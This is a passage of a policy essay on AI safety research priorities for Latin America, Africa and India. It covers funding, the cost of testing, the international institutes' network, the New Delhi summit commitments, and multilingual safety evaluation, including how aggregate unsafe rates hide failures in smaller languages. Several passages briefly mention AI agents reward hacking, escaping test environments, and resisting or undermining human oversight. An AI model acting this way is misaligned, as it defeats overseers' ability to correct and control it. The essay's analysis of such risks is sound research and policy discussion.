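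Latin American economists had described a similar loss of influence decades earlier. According to *La IA en el Sur Global* (Khauaja, 2026), dependency theory arose in the mid-20th century to explain why the region had not caught up with Europe and North America. Dependency theorists argued that poor countries stayed poor because they exported cheap raw materials, imported expensive manufactured goods and relied on technology that rich countries owned, not simply because they were at an earlier stage of development. Local elites often helped to maintain this arrangement. Khauaja sees the same pattern in AI, where countries in the South supply data and low-paid labour and then import the finished systems.

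*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* calls gradual disempowerment "structurally the same dynamic" as dependency. In both, people lose influence through many ordinary economic decisions that are hard to reverse, and no single event marks the loss. But the two theories start from different views of today's economy. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example of the economy working fairly well for people, because consumers in rich countries can reliably buy it, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the supply chain has problems. A dependency theorist would start with the farmer, who sells a raw material cheaply and has little say in its price.

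The theories also differ on what happens to labour. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), Lechuga López and Lara point out that colonial economies, however brutal, needed workers. A highly automated economy might not, so workers in poor countries could go from exploited to irrelevant. They could lose access to credit, insurance and contracts even before machines replaced them, because AI systems favour people with standardised digital records. The child-welfare system may already do something similar. It rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, and many migrant children lack the identity number that would put them in its data.

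This difference affects the remedies, because a government that treated dependence on foreign technology and workers' loss of bargaining power as one problem could easily make one of them worse. If Brazilian companies replaced half their office staff with AI that Brazilians had built and owned, the country would depend less on foreign technology, but its workers would have less bargaining power. An international agreement to slow automation could protect workers everywhere while leaving a few American and Chinese companies in control of the most capable systems.

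Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it, as if people would lose their influence without organising. Latin American history partly supports this objection. Governments in the region used tariffs and public investment to build local industry in the 1950s and 1960s, and political movements later adopted dependency theory. But many of those industries still relied on foreign capital and technology, and military governments suppressed much of the opposition. People are likely to resist disempowerment, but they may not succeed.

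Gradual disempowerment is an important point of overlap between the two concerns. Someone worried about Brazilian sovereignty and someone worried about humanity's future could both track who makes decisions in public agencies, how much income goes to workers, and whether a state could still run its services if a supplier withdrew. The idea is less useful for other problems, such as facial recognition wrongly identifying a woman as a suspect, or an agent escaping a test environment next month. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), linked the concerns differently, arguing that present harms from AI could make other global catastrophes more likely. Both approaches risk treating present harm as important only because it could lead to something bigger, which is much of what Kereopa-Yorke objects to.

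### Research that serves both aims

Work on badly chosen targets would help with both concerns. The developers of the child-welfare model optimised what they could predict instead of what they wanted to prevent. Reward hacking by AI agents has a similar cause, because the score differs from what people want. In both cases, researchers can compare the score with outcomes not used in training, such as later evidence of abuse among children the model rated safe.

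Tests of AI-assisted fraud could also measure a dangerous ability of frontier models while helping to protect people whom criminals already target. Kraprayoon wants evaluators to work on these tests with people who know how scam networks in Southeast Asia operate. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model to resist attacks on its safeguards while treating groups fairly, which is close to what MiJaBench measures in Portuguese and English.

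Ordinary security work may also help with both kinds of failure. Eticas assessed a service that gives AI-generated advice to farmers in Kenya and India. Its developers had checked the quality of the answers carefully, but had no systematic defence against malicious instructions hidden in text and no plan for AI-related incidents. A team that learned to detect and stop such attacks would protect farmers now and be better prepared to supervise more capable agents.

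A common scale for harm would be harder to build. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) suggests measuring the scope, scale and likelihood of the harm a model could do to particular human rights. An evaluator could in principle use these measures for both a wrongful refusal of benefits and a loss of control. But while past cases can show how often a welfare system makes mistakes, estimates of the chance of losing control depend heavily on judgement, and small changes in them could reverse the ranking.

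### Where the aims compete

Auditing a welfare system requires people who can get records from ministries and interview caseworkers, while testing for loss of control requires engineers with access to frontier models. A small institute has to choose which to hire. If its country has no frontier developer, it should probably start with audits, because its government can order its own agencies to cooperate but has little power over a laboratory in California. Eticas' 13 quick assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region found fixable problems in every system, so audits could lead to improvements quickly. A frontier developer is in a different position because outsiders cannot fully test its model before release.

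Postponing all work on loss of control until the audits are done would still be a mistake. A country that trains nobody in the subject will have to rely on foreign experts in an emergency. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, present risks are no reason to ignore more distant ones. An institute could keep one or two specialists on frontier risks while most of its staff audit systems in use.

Hiring more people doesn't remove the need to choose between open and closed models. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program said at the Brookings webinar that access to models lets African researchers examine them and build local services, but that foreign companies decide what to share and can change their minds. Keeping the most capable models closed, so that developers can withdraw a dangerous one, would leave African hospitals and schools more dependent on those companies.

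## Who sets the priorities, and what labs and institutes have changed

To change what AI safety research covers, a researcher in Nairobi or Bogotá needs a salary, a model to test, and some contact with the people who write the rules for testing. Foreign organisations control much of this and can change their minds, as Grace Chege said of access to models. Several of them have recently promised to pay more attention to languages other than English, but few have explained how anyone could check that they kept the promise.

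### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the main funder of efforts to build up AI safety research in Latin America. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the field estimates that its grants total roughly $800,000. The total is probably higher, because the two grants Coefficient Giving recommended to Condor Camp alone came to about $954,000. Smaller programmes rely mostly on other donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but appear to have no budget specifically for safety.

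Relying on so few donors makes programmes fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its founders' charitable giving collapsed too, and effective altruist groups across the region cancelled outreach. Universities and ministries may also be wary of a programme funded entirely from abroad, because it can look like a branch of someone else's movement.

Foreign donors probably have more influence over which projects start than over what researchers conclude. British and Canadian public money partly funded the work of Ireri and colleagues, who criticise the thresholds that leading American and British developers use. But a donor who worries about loss of control is more likely to pay for a course on monitoring a model's reasoning than for an audit of a welfare office.

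Small projects can cost very little. A research weekend in Bogotá, one of 17 sites in an international competition, cost about $3,430, and Apart Research, which ran the competition, paid about $3,030 of that. Most of the 33 participants had never worked on AI safety, and their teams won 4 of the competition's 13 awards. The local organiser, who worked unpaid alongside a full-time job, concluded that the main constraint was organisers' time rather than talent or money. Money is still part of the problem, though, because a salary would buy that time.

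Far larger sums go towards getting people to use AI. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026) reported a pledge about a thousand times the size of Condor Camp's grants. The pledge serves a different purpose and covers many more countries, but 1% of it would be $10 million, the average budget of a government safety institute according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

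### What it costs to test a model

Outside researchers who test a closed model usually pay its developer for every token the model writes. Ireri and colleagues call this a "safety tax" on African institutions. They estimate that a project needing 50 million output tokens, at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month, but those figures multiply to $500. Their footnote cites a price-comparison website and does not explain the difference. They may have given a yearly total as a monthly one, since twelve months at $500 is $6,000.

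At these prices, tokens are affordable for many studies. In Zhang and colleagues' study of safety across languages, each model version produced 31,500 answers. If each answer were 500 tokens long, testing one version would cost about $160, and testing all 61 would cost just under $10,000. Grading costs extra, and models that reason at length before answering can use several times as many tokens.

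Human graders are harder to pay for. The institutes' joint test in ten languages produced more than 12,000 answers from two models. At two minutes per answer, reading them all once would take more than 400 hours. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons need graders who are fluent in the language and expert in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity, and the Frontier Model Forum describes such people as scarce. Export-control laws can also restrict who may see the questions, so a qualified expert abroad may not be allowed to grade the answers.

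Researchers can avoid token fees by running an open model themselves, but they then need equipment. Ireri and colleagues put the price of refurbished machines for the largest models at $40,000 to $300,000 or more. A machine for a model with 70 billion parameters costs about $4,500 to $9,000. Researchers can save money through quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model may not refuse exactly the same requests as the original, so testers should compare a sample of answers from both.

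Ireri and colleagues also suggest sharing equipment between institutions and applying for computing grants from developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grants are useful, but they give a team a reason not to embarrass the company it depends on. Local tests also take time, so a team that collects new data from Kenyan clinics may get a more accurate result too late to inform the health ministry's choice of system.

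### Who belongs to the institutes' network

Government institutes coordinate their testing through a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

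*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America. India and China are also absent, although both have national bodies for AI safety. No Latin American government runs a safety institute yet. Brazil announced at the 2025 Paris summit that it would create one focused on environmental uses of AI, and two Brazilian think tanks have proposed an advisory institute suited to a country that uses frontier models but doesn't build them.

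Membership matters because the network is starting to set out how others should test models. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, which covers choosing what to measure, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance, and running tests and recording the results. AISI's summary does not list the choice of languages as a topic, although most members had helped run the joint test.

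The American member, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), seems to have had a strong influence. NIST (2026) writes that the network's preliminary consensus on automated tests reflects many of its own efforts, and AISI describes the new guidance as building on an American document. NIST also says its centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably promote their own interests too, but few have as many staff or such close links with the leading developers. A small country can still take the lead if it pays for the work, as Singapore did with the joint test.

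Institutes with little money may get more from a companion paper by the French institute, which AISI summarises. The paper recommends that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with a small test. For example, if a health ministry had to choose between two chatbots for Kiswahili-speaking patients, a hundred questions from local nurses might be enough to rule one out. The ministry would not need to test whether either model could design a pathogen.

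### Two international statements of research priorities

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, and the Singapore Consensus both try to describe what researchers around the world consider important. The report covered bias in 2025 but no longer does. Its eight sections on risks range from scams to loss of control, and none is mainly about language or unequal access. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and calls for fair access to computing power and data.

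The report does discuss language, and the Frontier Model Forum cites it as identifying multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area. But a chatbot that insults a caste is harder to fit within the report's narrower scope, unless the insult also reveals a weakness in how developers train frontier models.

The Singapore Consensus comes from meetings that the Singapore government organises. The Frontier Model Forum says that the first edition, from 2025, identified multilingual safety as a shared international priority. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists three priorities as critical after the past year's developments: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of open models, and systems that resist or undermine human oversight. Multilingual safety is not among the three, though this doesn't mean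 that the drafters abandoned it.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition. Eight of the 14 steering committee members, a majority, work at institutions in Singapore or China. The resulting priorities would nevertheless look familiar to researchers at a laboratory in California. One likely reason is that China and Singapore also have advanced developers or testing institutes, which face many of the same technical problems. No committee member lists an institution in India, Africa or Latin America, although the contributors include an official from India's technology ministry and Stephanie Kasaon, who worked on both African agendas.

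Some changes in the second edition bring it closer to those agendas. It treats societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, as a separate area of research, which resembles Ireri and colleagues' attention to vulnerability. It also calls for research on child safety and for trials of how AI affects mental health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine. These proposals address deployment harms but do not depend on where a user lives.

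### What companies promised in New Delhi

The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, concentrated on existential risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), later summits covered a broader range of subjects, and the one in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on the real-world impact of AI. It was also the first of these summits in the Global South. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration.

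Companies made two voluntary commitments at the summit. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. The second is to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) adds that the companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise, but remain free to choose their tools and methods. A company that tests three languages and one that tests forty could therefore both claim to have met the second commitment.

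The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies involved, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It does not mention any Chinese developer or xAI, whose Grok models had the highest rates of unsafe answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the language commitment as the result of years of research and advocacy, but warns that it could become a "box-checking exercise". It calls for companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what has improved. It also calls for legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, because companies can choose their own evaluators under existing access programmes.

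Their example of a good test is Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The workers explained which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. A translated American health test would probably include too little about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India, and would not reflect how patients there ask about it.

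As language gained attention, other risks dropped out of the official results. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed loss of control, child safety and national security in the corridors, but that none of these "made it to the official outcome". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considered any commitments a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. A company can promise both to test its models in Hindi and to report attempts by its agents to escape. But a summit declaration needs the agreement of many governments, and better service in more languages is easier to agree on than limits on frontier models.

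Someone also has to check whether companies keep their promises. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, undertakes to track progress on commitments from all the summits. In July 2026 it announced a public progress hub and an independent report (Partnership on AI, 2026). These are also promises, but if the tracking shows which companies tested which languages, companies could find it much harder to satisfy the New Delhi commitment with a press release.

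### Access for 3.4 billion people

In the Gates Foundation's later *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as Masakhane and Deep Learning Indaba, two African research networks, and AI4Bharat, an Indian language-technology group. They plan to build open datasets, measure progress with benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect users' privacy, consent and control over data.

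The goal covers access and usefulness but includes no target for refusals or harmful answers. The partners acknowledge that mistranslation can lead to misunderstanding and bad decisions. But a model could meet a target for fluent Hausa and still tell Hausa speakers that a toxic product is safe. If the coalition succeeds, many more people will depend on how models behave in these languages, so it would make sense to add safety to the benchmarks before the tools reach those people.

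In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, and changed some passages in response. This gave people outside the company some influence over the principles themselves, which a language benchmark does not do. However, OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. A sample of 1,000 people spread evenly over 20 countries would include only 50 from each, too few to represent the disagreements within India or Nigeria.

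### What developers now recommend for testing

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, wrote that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and that where it does, it covers only a few languages with plenty of text. Researchers in India and Africa have complained of this for years. The forum accepted much of their criticism, though it published advice rather than test results. It recommended tests written by native speakers, and warned against relying only on translated English questions or on machine graders that nobody has checked in the language concerned.

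It also points out that testers often can't tell which part of a product has failed. A chatbot usually combines a language model with separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a harmful answer in Tamil gets through, the model may have failed to refuse, the filters may have failed to recognise the Tamil, or both. Testing the model with and without its filters would show the developer which to repair.

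For weapons and cyberattacks, the forum wants developers to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Uplift can differ by language even when the model's answers are equally good. Suppose a novice completes 30% of a task using web searches in English and 40% with the model's help. In a language with less technical material online, the same novice might complete 10% with searches and 30% with the model. The model adds 10 points in English and 20 in the other language, so a developer who tested only in English would underestimate the uplift in the other language.

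AILuminate, a public test from the industry consortium MLCommons, already covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, according to the forum. The forum lists Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese as planned additions, but no African language.

### How an average hides a failure

The forum also recommends that developers report results separately for each language. An overall rate can improve while a model becomes more dangerous for some of its users, as this invented case shows. English accounts for 90% of a model's use, and 1% of its English answers are unsafe. Other languages account for the remaining 10%, and 4% of answers in them are unsafe. The overall rate is

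0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

Other languages contribute 0.4 of the 1.3 points, so people who use them get 31% of the unsafe answers but account for only 10% of the use. The table shows what happens if the developer makes answers in English safer.

| | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in other languages | Overall | Share of unsafe answers outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | 4% | 1.3% | 31% |
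| English improves | 0.5% | 4% | 0.85% | 47% |
| English improves, other languages get worse | 0.5% | 8% | 1.25% | 64% |

In the last row, the overall rate is lower than at first, even though the model has become twice as dangerous outside English. Smaller languages affect the average even less. If Hausa made up 0.1% of use and 30% of Hausa answers were unsafe, they would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. A Hausa speaker can therefore learn very little from Anthropic's overall claims about Claude Opus 5.

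These weights also reflect who uses AI today. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in some countries more than half the population uses it, but that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A developer who sets priorities by current use will give little weight to people who use AI less partly because models work badly in their languages. The New Delhi commitment on usage data would help if companies included the share of use in each language, because outsiders could then calculate how failures are distributed.

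Reporting safety results for each language requires much larger tests. If the true unsafe rate is 4%, a test of 100 prompts will usually produce between 1 and 8 unsafe answers, a range too wide to reliably distinguish 4% from 1%. With 1,000 prompts, the count will usually fall between about 28 and 52. Testing 40 languages this way would produce 40,000 answers, and reading them at two minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours.

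The forum therefore suggests dividing languages into tiers. Developers would test a model's full abilities in a group of priority languages, do basic tests in others, and set a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. They would choose the priority languages by criteria such as number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers and the available data. This is a practical way to spend a limited budget, but using available data as a criterion could put the languages with the weakest safeguards in the least tested group. The forum recommends covering more languages when testing whether safeguards can be bypassed, because an attacker can use any language, including one that few customers speak.

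### The case against moving resources

There are good reasons not to move many researchers from work on loss of control to work on languages. Few people can do either kind of work well, the remaining time may be short, and loss of control would harm speakers of Yoruba along with everyone else. Casper and Mindermann report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify whether this oversight works.

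If misalignment works the same way everywhere, as Ireri and colleagues argue, that is also a reason to keep specialists where they are. A team in London that finds a way to prevent reward hacking may help users in Lagos without knowing anything about Nigeria. Ireri and colleagues still want local evaluations.

Given the invented averages, a developer who wanted to prevent as many unsafe answers as possible might instead reasonably start with English. English speakers have the lower rate but receive 69% of all unsafe answers. Halving the English rate would lower the overall rate by 0.45 points, while eliminating every failure in the other languages would lower it by only 0.4. But an English rate that is already low may be harder to reduce. In the European refusal experiment, examples in more languages removed most of the larger model's remaining failures in lower-resource languages. A wrong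 answer may also do more harm where the user has no doctor or lawyer to consult.

Hiring people for this work often doesn't take specialists away from research on loss of control. A Hausa speaker who writes test questions about local medicines, for example, probably wouldn't otherwise be studying how to supervise advanced agents. But the developer has limited money, computing power and engineering time, and someone still has to use the results to change the model.

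It is still unclear whether more capable models will close the language gap without special effort. As a model learns to understand Hausa better, it may apply refusals it learned in English, but the available results give this idea only limited support. In the European experiment, after English-only training, the larger Llama model gave more harmful answers in lower-resource languages than the smaller one, and Zhang and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably safer. Most of those models, however, are well behind the current frontier.

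Ability could also improve faster than safety. A model that writes fluent Lao but has learned few refusals in it could be much more useful to a Lao-speaking scammer than one that writes clumsy Lao. Developers could check whether this is happening by asking each new model the same questions in Lao before adding any safety training in that language. If harmful answers became rarer as the models' Lao improved, developers could safely spend less on that language. If harmful answers became more common, waiting for a better model would make the problem worse.
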